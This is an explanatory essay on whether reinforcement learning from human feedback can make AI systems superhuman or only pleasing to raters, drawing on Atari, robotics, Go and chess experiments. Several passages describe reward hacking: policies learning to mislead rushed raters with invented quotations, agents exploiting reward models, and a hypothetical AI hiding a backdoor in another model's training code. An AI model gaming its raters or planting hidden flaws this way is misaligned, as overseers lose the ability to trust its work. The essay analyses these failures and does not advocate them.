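# Can human feedback yield superhuman capabilities, or only human-pleasing behaviour?

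## Imitation, human feedback and what counts as superhuman

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare several attempts by the system and say which they prefer, and training then makes output of the preferred kind more likely. This means nobody has to write out the right answer or program a rule for scoring the output. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. Most of their developers have used some form of RLHF since ChatGPT made it widely known in late 2022.

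Researchers disagree about how capable human feedback can make an AI system. People can often judge work they could not have done themselves, which suggests a system might learn to outdo the people who train it. But the training rewards whatever those people approve of, and they may approve of bad work that looks good. Weighing these arguments requires some understanding of how the training works and what "superhuman" means.

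### Demonstrations and judgements

The simplest way to teach a system from people is imitation. A person, called the demonstrator, performs the task, for example by writing an answer to a question or steering a robot through a movement. Training then adjusts the system until it tends to do the same in the same situation. A language model is trained one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the question and the answer so far, it learns to put a higher probability on the token the demonstrator wrote next. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning.

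Imitation trains a model to reproduce the demonstrator's answer, including its weak points. If the model would have given a better answer, training counts the difference as an error. For some tasks, there is also nothing to copy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. People would struggle to show it how to move, but they can tell by watching whether it moved well. The paper's method is meant for tasks where people "can only recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it".

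A rater, who judges outputs by comparing, scoring or approving them, supplies a different kind of information. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that fine-tuning on demonstrations works token by token, whereas feedback applies to a whole response. Feedback indicates which response is better without prescribing one, and it also marks responses to avoid. Training on comparisons is therefore not limited by how well the rater can write. Even if the system produces two answers that are both better than anything the rater could have written, training can still improve it, provided the rater can pick the better one.

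### The procedure step by step

In practice developers combine imitation with feedback. The version that others copied comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model built to continue text, and turned it into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who served both as demonstrators and as raters. The contractors first wrote good answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts, and imitating these gave the team a starting policy. (The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that turns prompts into answers.) Then came the feedback itself:

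1. Sample outputs. The policy answers each prompt several times. For InstructGPT this meant about 33,000 prompts with between four and nine answers each.
2. Collect comparisons. Raters put the answers to a prompt in order. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. Fit a reward model. A second network learns to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
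4. Optimise the policy. The policy answers prompts (31,000 of them, with no human ratings attached), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well.

Fitting the reward model takes a bridge from choices to numbers, since raters only ever say "this one". The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, and sets the probability that a rater prefers A at

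$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. With equal scores, each answer has a 50% chance. If A is 1 point ahead, its chance is 73%, and if it is 3 points ahead, its chance is 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these chances unchanged. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

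To fit the model, developers run it on the pairs that raters have compared. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Suppose the model scores answer A one point higher than answer B. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the average penalty, which moves the scores towards values that reproduce how often raters prefer one kind of answer to another.

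The formula allows for disagreement among raters, but treats it as random and less likely as the gap between two scores widens. Christiano and colleagues thought this overestimated raters' reliability, so they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring option below 95%, however wide the gap. Neither version accounts for mistakes that raters share. If most raters mistake a confident tone for knowledge, confident answers win more comparisons and get higher scores.

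In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted a rater's choices nearly as well as a second rater's choices did. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the raters predicted 72.4% of those raters' choices and 69.6% of the other raters' choices.

Developers optimise the policy to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting one. Developers use this penalty because the reward model was trained on answers that earlier policies tended to give, and its scores become less reliable for answers unlike those.

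Most developers repeat the steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they keep renewing the comparisons, test prompts and reward models.

### Success, approval and learned reward

Three quantities are easily confused here, and much of the argument about RLHF depends on distinguishing them. Success is how well the output does what people wanted, whether or not anyone can tell. Approval is the judgement that raters give under their working conditions. The learned reward is the reward model's score, used in place of approval because asking a person every time would cost too much. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinctions, separating correctness, which typically takes several experts without a time limit to establish, from the ratings of individuals in a hurry, and both of these from the learned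 reward that training maximises.

In an invented example modelled on one of their tasks, a rater has three minutes and is given a long story, a question about it with two possible answers, and the policy's choice with an argument for it. The percentages and scores below are also invented.

| Output | Success | Approval (raters who accept it) | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, with a bare one-line reason | Correct | 55% | 0.4 |
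| Wrong choice, with a real quotation that seems to support it | Wrong | 70% | 1.1 |
| Wrong choice, argued at length, with a quotation that is not in the story | Wrong | 35% | 1.9 |

The bare answer ranks first on success, the neat quotation on approval, and the long argument on learned reward. The long argument scores highest on learned reward because thorough answers with quotations usually won earlier comparisons, and the reward model learned to favour length and quotation marks but not to detect fake quotations. Training would push the policy towards the long argument. If the developers noticed, collected new comparisons and repaired the reward model until it predicted raters perfectly, training would instead push the policy towards the neat quotation, which is still wrong. More data about raters' choices can bring the learned reward closer to approval, but bringing approval closer to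 success requires changing how raters work or what they can check.

Wen and colleagues measured such gaps in a programming task. Their raters tended to try a few simple tests on each program, so the researchers built a training reward that a program earned by passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement, almost as closely as different raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so the reward predicted what raters would accept better than correctness did.

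Not every study of "true" reward concerns success. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the standard experiment on what happens when a policy optimises a learned reward hard. It used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold score first rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, then levelled off and fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the number of comparisons limits the gain. In a simplified mathematical model they proved that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

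$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance that the policy may move. Where the data are the limit, squaring the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million, raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons that a large reward model supplied, fitted the curve closely. But the gold score in both works represents what raters prefer. The results bear on how far the learned reward can stand in for approval, and leave open whether the raters were right.

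The same caution applies to the best-known figure for InstructGPT, which measures approval: raters preferred the output of its largest version to that of GPT-3 85% of the time. How much this matters depends on the task. If a user wants a warmer letter, success is mostly a matter of whether the reader finds it warm, but a rater's approval doesn't determine whether a bug has been fixed. Even in matters of taste, approval is an imperfect measure because, as Ouyang and colleagues concede, their raters had not written the prompts and could misread what the user wanted.

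### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Claims that feedback can or cannot yield superhuman systems often have different achievements in mind. There are at least four bars that a system might clear:

- its output is better than the demonstrator's;
- its output is better than the rater could have produced;
- its output is better than that of the best human at the task;
- its output is beyond what raters can assess, so that under their working conditions they cannot tell whether it is good.

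The same 40 or so people wrote the demonstrations and rated the outputs for InstructGPT, so outperforming the demonstrators would have meant outperforming the raters, and vice versa. But if amateurs rate a system that has learned from experts, it may, for example, write better contracts than any of its raters could and still write worse ones than the lawyers it copied.

A system that outperforms its human demonstrators may still be far behind the best humans, because a demonstrator may be a contractor working through a queue of prompts rather than a specialist.

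Whether raters can assess an output depends on the raters as much as on the output. When a chess program beats the world champion, a beginner can confirm the win from the final position, even though the program plays better than any human. A rater who knows no tax law may be unable to assess competent, ordinary tax advice, but could do so with a week and a tax adviser to consult.

Evidence for one bar therefore may not carry over to another. If independent experts prefer a system's answers to its demonstrators' answers, that doesn't show that the system exceeds the best human. Showing that requires a comparison with the strongest people in the field or a result that anybody can verify. When raters cannot assess the output, success has to be measured by something other than their ratings. Raters' ability to recognise good work may take a system past what they could produce themselves, but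 this argument doesn't apply where they can no longer tell good work from bad.

### The two claims

The argument that human feedback can yield superhuman capabilities rests on good behaviour being easier to identify than to demonstrate. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) grant that RLHF at its best draws on this advantage, though their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is mostly about the method's faults. For the argument to hold, raters must correctly order outputs they could not have produced, the reward model must extend that ordering to new outputs, and training must find outputs near the top of it. The policy should then outperform both the people who demonstrated the task and those who rated its outputs.

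The pessimistic argument starts from the fact that the reward model learns from human approval rather than from a true measure of how good the output is. Casper and colleagues argue that a policy can therefore gain by exploiting the difference between good work and work that people rate as good. They class this as a fundamental limitation, meaning that developers cannot fully remove it while the method remains a form of RLHF. They say the same of people's poor judgement on difficult tasks, which they expect to matter most with superhuman systems. On this view, harder training makes a system better at pleasing its raters, and the work itself improves only as long as better work is what pleases them.

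Both sides can accept that training raises the score it aims at. They disagree about whether raters would choose outputs that are better than their own or outputs that only seem better. The answer may well differ from task to task. One can expect people to recognise a good backflip by a simulated robot, one of the behaviours that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017, but doubt that they would recognise good legal advice.

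### Human ratings in 2025 and 2026

Developers of leading models no longer rely on human ratings alone for "post-training", the training that follows a model's initial training on raw text. Lambert calls RLHF "now just one piece of post-training", which he divides into imitation of good answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks that test the output without human judgement. He credits preference training mainly with improving style and capturing wishes that people find hard to put into words, and with a smaller gain in capability. He credits the automatic checks with raising performance where a program can verify the answer. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, combines these methods. Its developers ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until results stopped improving, and in a later stage they combined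 such problems with reward models for general preferences.

Developers also use language models instead of people to compare another model's outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a form of feedback that scales well but may pass on the judging model's biases. If the judging model itself learned from human preferences, its ratings still depend indirectly on human approval.

Companies disclose little about how much of each kind of training data and feedback they use. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* mentions supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning in the training corpus, which could come from people or models. Such mixtures make it hard to attribute a skill to any one source. If a 2026 model outperforms expert programmers,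 its score alone cannot show whether human raters contributed much to that skill or nothing at all.

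## Recognising good work without being able to produce it

The argument that human feedback can take a system past its teachers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can tell better work from worse even when they could not have produced the better work themselves.
2. The system sometimes produces such work, or can find it by trying many possibilities.
3. The reward model carries people's judgement over to outputs that they have not seen.
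4. So a policy trained on the learned reward can come to outperform the demonstrator.

Christiano and colleagues relied on this reasoning in 2017. Leike, Krueger and colleagues turned it into explicit assumptions for a DeepMind research plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They assumed that a system can learn its user's intentions accurately enough to act on them, and that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". They warned that nobody could guarantee the plan's success.

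Leike and colleagues argue against relying on demonstrations because a person who demonstrates a task must know which actions lead to a good result. They think that copying such a person will not usually make a system strongly superhuman. Someone who judges results only has to recognise a good one. The system must then work out which of its actions produced that result, a problem that researchers call credit assignment. In Go, for example, it would have to work out which of a hundred or more moves won the game.

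### How much an unreliable rater can achieve

The premise about recognition allows raters to be wrong sometimes. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to some prompt follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A rater's impression of each answer equals its true quality plus an error, which is also normal with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent of the quality and of one another. This is a poor rater, since half the variance in the impressions is error.

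Given two answers, the rater picks the better one 75% of the time. The rater picks the worse one only when their errors favour it by more than the real gap in quality. The errors favour the worse answer half the time, and because errors and qualities have the same spread, they exceed the gap in half of those cases, or 25% of the time overall.

Now let the rater look at n answers and keep the one that makes the best impression. The impressions have a standard deviation of √2, and on average half of an answer's lead in impression is a lead in quality. If m_n is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, the answer that the rater keeps lies above the policy's average by an expected

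$$\frac{1}{2}\times\sqrt{2}\,m_n=\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

For 16 answers, m_n is about 1.77 and the rater gains 1.25 standard deviations. For 100 answers, m_n is about 2.51 and the gain is 1.77. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, the gain is m_n divided by √(1 + σ²).

| Standard deviation of the rater's error | Chance of picking the better of two | Gain from best of 16 | Gain from best of 100 |
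|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect rater) | 100% | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.79 |

An answer 1.25 standard deviations above the average is better than about 89% of the policy's answers. A rater who is wrong one time in four does as well picking from 100 answers as a perfect rater does picking from 16, and even one who is barely better than chance gains something.

If the policy began by imitating a demonstrator and its average answer is as good as the demonstrator's, the best of 16 answers will usually be better than the demonstrator's typical work. But if the demonstrator's typical answer is two standard deviations above the policy's average, a perfect rater would have to choose from about 27 answers to match it on average, and the 75% rater from about 260.

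Picking the best of a batch improves one answer, whereas training makes the policy produce more answers like the winners. The next batch then varies around a higher average, and selection starts again from there. Over many rounds this could add up to far more than the gains in the table, if the answers keep varying in quality and the rater's errors don't grow. The second condition is the doubtful one, because answers probably get harder to tell apart as they move beyond what the rater is used to, which amounts to moving down a row in the table.

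Extra raters reduce random error. Averaging four independent impressions of each answer halves the standard deviation of the error and raises the gain from picking the top-rated of 16 answers to 1.58. Averaging does not remove mistakes that raters share, and the calculation assumes there are none.

The reward model adds its own errors. If these are as large as the rater's and independent of them, the gain from 16 answers falls from 1.25 to 1.02. The gain may be larger than that, because a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, in which random errors partly cancel. Its scores can therefore be steadier than any single rater's, as long as the new answers resemble those it was trained on.

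### A backflip, a joke and a proof

The backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot fits the premises well. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls it "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers gave the feedback themselves, choosing between clips one or two seconds long, and needed about 900 choices and less than an hour. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but the resulting flip looked less elegant.

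The robot started with random movements and accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice while a person gave feedback. The person could compare two failed attempts and choose the one closer to a backflip, so there was no need to wait for the robot to complete one by chance. A long series of these choices led the policy to a complete backflip.

The reward model worked only while people kept supplying it with new comparisons. In separate tests, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, and on Pong, a video game of table tennis, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* attributes this to the reward model overestimating the value of situations on which it had no feedback.

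Jokes are also easier to recognise than to write. Many people who could never write a good joke will laugh at one, and since jokes are mostly meant to make people laugh, approval is close to success. A language model can easily generate hundreds of attempts. The reward model is the likely weakness, because a joke works partly by surprise, but a model that has learned to score a joke highly will give it the same score the thousandth time. Unless raters keep judging the policy's latest output and marking down jokes they have heard before, training may lead the policy to repeat a few jokes that have stopped being funny.

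Someone who could never have found a long mathematical proof may still be able to follow it line by line. But a proof is correct only if every step is, so a rater who has checked nine-tenths of it cannot yet vouch for it. Failed proofs are also hard to rank. A rater can easily see which of two bad backflips is better, but a failed proof with an obvious blunder may contain the idea that works, while a tidier one may be hopeless. Raters who prefer the tidier proof steer the search away from the answer. A policy that writes its proofs in a formal language avoids the problem, because a computer can check them, but then its success is not evidence about human feedback.

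### Steps, outcomes and move 37

In each of these cases the rater sees the finished work, but the results of a strategy for a company or a nature reserve may take ten years to appear. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among the reasons people may be unable to evaluate an outcome. They give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, and accept that unaided raters cannot train a system for such tasks.

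Since training can't wait ten years, raters would have to judge the plan instead of its result. An experienced manager may well judge plans better than chance, and the table shows that this is useful if the manager's errors are random. But it is hard to measure how much better than chance the manager is, because the results arrive years later and usually depend partly on luck.

A move in Go shows how much the two kinds of judgement can differ. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game puzzled the experts watching. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a report by the journalist Cade Metz that the commentators "couldn't even begin to evaluate the merits of the move". According to Google Arts & Culture, one of them double-checked his screens in case there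 had been a mistake. Google DeepMind puts the chance of a player using the move at 1 in 10,000.

If raters had been choosing between AlphaGo's move 37 and a conventional alternative at the time, most would probably have chosen the alternative, and training on their choices would have made such moves rarer. AlphaGo instead began by imitating human players' moves, then played a vast number of games against itself and learned from who won, which anyone who knows the rules can determine. Move 37 therefore supports the claim that judging outcomes can take a system past the best human, and is evidence against judging one step at a time. But it is weak evidence about human feedback, because no person rated the games AlphaGo learned from.

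Move 37's fame also rests on less evidence than one might think. AlphaGo's win doesn't by itself show that the move decided the game. In an interview with the University of Toronto, an AlphaGo researcher said that it is generally quite difficult to tell which moves in Go are decisive. People who cite the move often take its merit on trust. In the forum post *What was so great about Move 37*, the author admits to regularly using it as shorthand for ideas that no human would consider, despite never having played Go and knowing the move only from secondhand accounts.

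Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) describes professional Go players copying AlphaGo's opening moves, which experts might have thought ill-conceived two years earlier. The players did not fully understand how the moves led to victory and had not yet won consistently with them. They believed the moves were good because of AlphaGo's results, before they could judge the moves for themselves.

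Judging only outcomes also requires a great many attempts, because a single verdict on a long series of actions carries little information. That is practical in Go, where a computer can play and score the games, but not where a person has to look at each result. Christiano and colleagues compromised by showing people short clips. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Very short clips could be hard to understand, which the researchers suspect is why their policy never got past the first level of the video game Qbert when people supplied the feedback.

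Raters also may not be able to tell from an outcome how the system reached it. Leike and colleagues cite move 37 as the kind of creative solution developers hope for, but point out that such solutions are hard to distinguish from loopholes. A policy that exploits a bug in a simulator also does something no person would have recommended. A rater who looks only at the score will reward both the creative solution and the exploit.

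### Is checking easier than producing?

The theory of computation gives some support to the view that people can judge what they cannot make. With the methods known today, it can take a computer exponentially long to find a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and P is the class of those that can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as a more familiar example. He thinks the asymmetry between solving and checking is becoming one of the most important ideas in AI, now that reinforcement learning works on a wide range of tasks.

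In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued, mainly from everyday examples, that work is easier to judge than to produce. Spectators can tell who is ahead in a sport they could not play, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and employers can assess work in far less time than it takes to do. He also cited NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where two committees reviewed the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review, yet the committees agreed on whether to accept it 77% of the time.

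That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Even when the committees agree, both can be wrong.

Leike also gave examples of things that are easier to produce than to judge. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell what the pills contain without laboratory equipment, and he observes that poor products often flood such markets. The supplement trade resembles what the pessimists expect from RLHF, since sellers compete for the approval of people who can't see what they are getting.

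*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, objects to the appeal to theory. It argues that problems belong to NP because their solutions are easy to check, so the theory does not show that checking is easier in general. For some other problems, checking is harder. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A commenter adds that anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone given only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

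The best reply in that discussion is that a customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Other commenters would ask for a proof along with the answer. Leike and colleagues suggest something similar for yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare "yes" can take as much work as answering the question. They suggest asking for an explanation too, because an explanation is usually easier to judge than to produce.

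This reply preserves much of the argument but limits what the policy can learn. Raters who reject everything they cannot check train the policy to produce only work they can check. That work may still be better than the demonstrator's and better than anything the raters could write. But the policy will not produce work that the raters cannot assess, and if they judge single steps, that excludes moves like AlphaGo's move 37.

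Sending work back helps less when the work must have no faults at all. The post's author notes that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure, and that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. A commenter answers that a reasonable chance of catching faults is enough for handing work to an AI system. The commenter adds that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, which is the idea behind giving raters AI assistants. But another participant observes that fixing reported flaws one by one never establishes that none are left.

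How much a hard-to-verify property matters depends on what the work is for. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post about handing AI safety research over to AI systems, the author argues that one such property can block the whole plan if people's survival depends on it. A critic replies that the claim was only ever that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy.

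The critic's distinction is correct, but it weakens the optimistic argument. Training depends on how accurate the raters are, which can't be inferred from whether judging is easier than producing. Assessing a ten-year strategy may be much easier than devising a good one, and people may still do it badly. Raters who find judging difficult and are right only 60% of the time can nevertheless improve a policy's average output, if their errors are random. A better average is enough for a system that drafts letters, but in software that controls a power station, the one serious hole in a hundred that a rater misses may be the only one that matters.

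### Output that has been selected to impress

A policy's output is picked out of thousands of variants for its effect on the person judging it, unlike the phones and conference papers in Leike's examples. In the calculation above, the highest-rated of 16 answers appears to be 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but its quality is only 1.25 above. The other 1.25 is rating error in its favour. The policy cannot learn to repeat random errors, but it can learn to repeat whatever raters consistently overrate.

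Leike himself calls this an important caveat. He notes that superhuman Go programs have turned out to have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. He also describes a hypothetical system that writes another model's training code and plants a hidden backdoor in that model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will pass the code. If reviewers are afraid to run the code because it might be malicious, he thinks they might find it easier to rewrite it from scratch than to find the flaw.

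He replies that even output designed to deceive may be easier to evaluate than to generate, but he doesn't claim to have shown this. Leike and colleagues, more practically, propose that people keep giving feedback while the policy trains, so that they can see what it has started to exploit and mark it down. They cite successes in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated movement, but they also say that whether developers can prevent such exploitation in practice is "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Anyone watching Pong would soon notice an endless rally, but a reviewer would miss a backdoor hidden in the random numbers every time, and the reviewer's approval would then count as evidence that the code was good.

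## Experiments in which agents surpassed their human teachers

Video games and simulated robots offer a clean test of whether feedback can make an agent better than its teachers, because a game's score measures success regardless of whether people approve of the play. In most of the early experiments, researchers hid the score from the agent, trained it only on people's judgements, and checked the score afterwards.

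### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and had them choose between two short clips at a time, as in the backflip experiment. A typical choice took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The raters needed little skill. For the Atari games, the researchers instructed them to play each game for five minutes before judging it. The researchers also blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent could not read it.

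They compared these agents with two other kinds. Some learned directly from the built-in reward, which was the game score or, for the robots, a formula based on things like position and speed. Others learned from synthetic labels, produced by a program that always chose the clip with the higher built-in reward.

On the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the built-in reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. The exception was a walking robot called Ant, which did clearly better with human comparisons, apparently because raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

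The Atari agents learned from 5,500 human comparisons per game, with mixed results. On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the game's score. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, agents trained on synthetic labels did almost as well but took longer to learn. On Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up, though they improved a good deal. Human labels usually worked as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, but they failed on Q\*bert.

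Human feedback worked best on Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking. An agent that explores at random rarely passes a car, so neither the score nor labels based on it give the agent much to learn from. The human raters rewarded any progress towards passing. Their agent outperformed A3C, the standard algorithm that learned from the score, and did about as well as DQN, another algorithm of the time.

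OpenAI's announcement described the performance as "sometimes superhuman", but the paper compares its agents with other agents, not with human players. The paper does support the claim that human ratings can replace a score. The robots probably met the second standard for "superhuman", output better than the rater could have produced, since the contractors could hardly have controlled all those joints themselves. The evidence is weak in places. Each human-rated result comes from a single run, one of the researchers did the rating for two of the robotics tasks, and the same method also produced a robot hand that only appeared to grasp objects.

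### An expert game tester as demonstrator

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) compared their agents with an expert game tester, who played between three and nine rounds of each of nine Atari games. The agent first imitated the tester's recorded play, then trained with a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons between clips of play, which would take a person about nine hours to make. In the version shown here, the researchers also added automatic comparisons that always ranked a clip of the tester above a clip of the agent's early play.

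| Game | Tester's average | Tester's best | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 |

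Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play on Pong and Enduro, which they point out even perfect imitation of the tester could not have achieved. They do not make this claim for Breakout, where the agent's average score was just above the tester's best. Breakout scores varied greatly between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel behind the wall of bricks.

"Superhuman" here means better than this one demonstrator, which is the first bar. The tester was not good at either game. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so the tester lost by an average of eight points. The researchers describe the tester's Enduro results as relatively poor, and an agent that never saw the demonstrations did better still, with about 1,600 points. On the games the tester played well, the agent usually scored far lower than the tester.

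The scores in the table also come from runs in which a program, rather than people, made the comparisons, using the hidden score. When contractors made the comparisons in separate runs, results were similar on most games and better on Beamrider, but clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Enduro is the only game on which the trained agents beat the tester in every condition, so it is the strongest case of human ratings training an agent to outperform a human player.

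Random labelling errors explain only part of the shortfall. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, but when the researchers added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance fell much only in Montezuma's Revenge. Other problems arose from the raters' attempts to help the agent. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not punish death, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, which created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

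Like these raters of Pong, the raters of Enduro in the 2017 experiment rewarded something that looked like a step towards success. Getting closer to the car in front does lead to overtaking it, and the Enduro raters gave the agent better guidance than the score did. But hitting the ball is only loosely connected with winning at Pong.

Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the agents found behaviour that the reward model overvalued. When comparisons continued during training, these failures were only temporary.

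### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

An agent can also surpass a demonstrator without feedback on its own play, if somebody ranks the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) addresses a weakness of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from someone's behaviour. These methods usually look for a reward under which the behaviour is nearly optimal, so if the demonstrator plays badly, the agent learns a reward that favours bad play.

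The T-REX method takes several demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward model so that a higher-ranked demonstration gets a higher total reward, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as RLHF. Suppose a robot covers 2, 4 and 7 metres in three demonstrations, ranked in that order. A reward that grows with distance explains the ranking. It also gives a higher total to a run of 30 metres, which nobody has demonstrated, and reinforcement learning can then search for a way to achieve it.

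For each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents, ranked by true score. It beat the best demonstration on seven games. It scored 221 on Breakout, against 32 for the best demonstration, and 587 on Enduro, against 84. On Pong it still lost on average, but by 2 points instead of 6. On Hero it scored 0, against 13,235. T-REX's scores are the best average from three training runs, which somewhat overstates its typical performance.

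Extrapolation can go wrong because many reward functions may fit the same ranking of poor attempts but score better attempts differently. On Pong, the reward model learned to give higher rewards to long games that nobody clearly won or lost. On Q\*bert, its predictions matched the true score poorly outside the range of the demonstrations, yet the agent scored 32,346, while the demonstrators' best score was 800. The agent had found a repeatable way to make an enemy called Coily jump off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations contained.

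Two separate tests of T-REX involved people. In one, it learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by their true scores. It significantly outperformed the best of them on Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not on Montezuma's Revenge or Ms. Pac-Man. In the other, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk compared recordings of partly trained agents. The researchers collected six votes on each pair, discarded ties and pairs that most workers were unsure about, and used the most common answer. These answers were right for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator on five of the eight games.

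That second result supports the previous section's calculation about unreliable raters. But Brown and colleagues did not combine human demonstrations with human rankings, so neither test shows an agent surpassing human players by learning from human judgement. The first test does show an agent clearing the first bar against novices.

### Imitation that outperforms the people imitated

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found an exception to Ibarz and colleagues' claim that imitation cannot significantly exceed human performance. They trained small language models to predict the next character in text records of chess games from the site Lichess. The models received no ratings of the moves and no explicit rules of chess. One model learned only from games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

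The researchers then measured the models' own ratings in games against Stockfish, a chess program. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its players.

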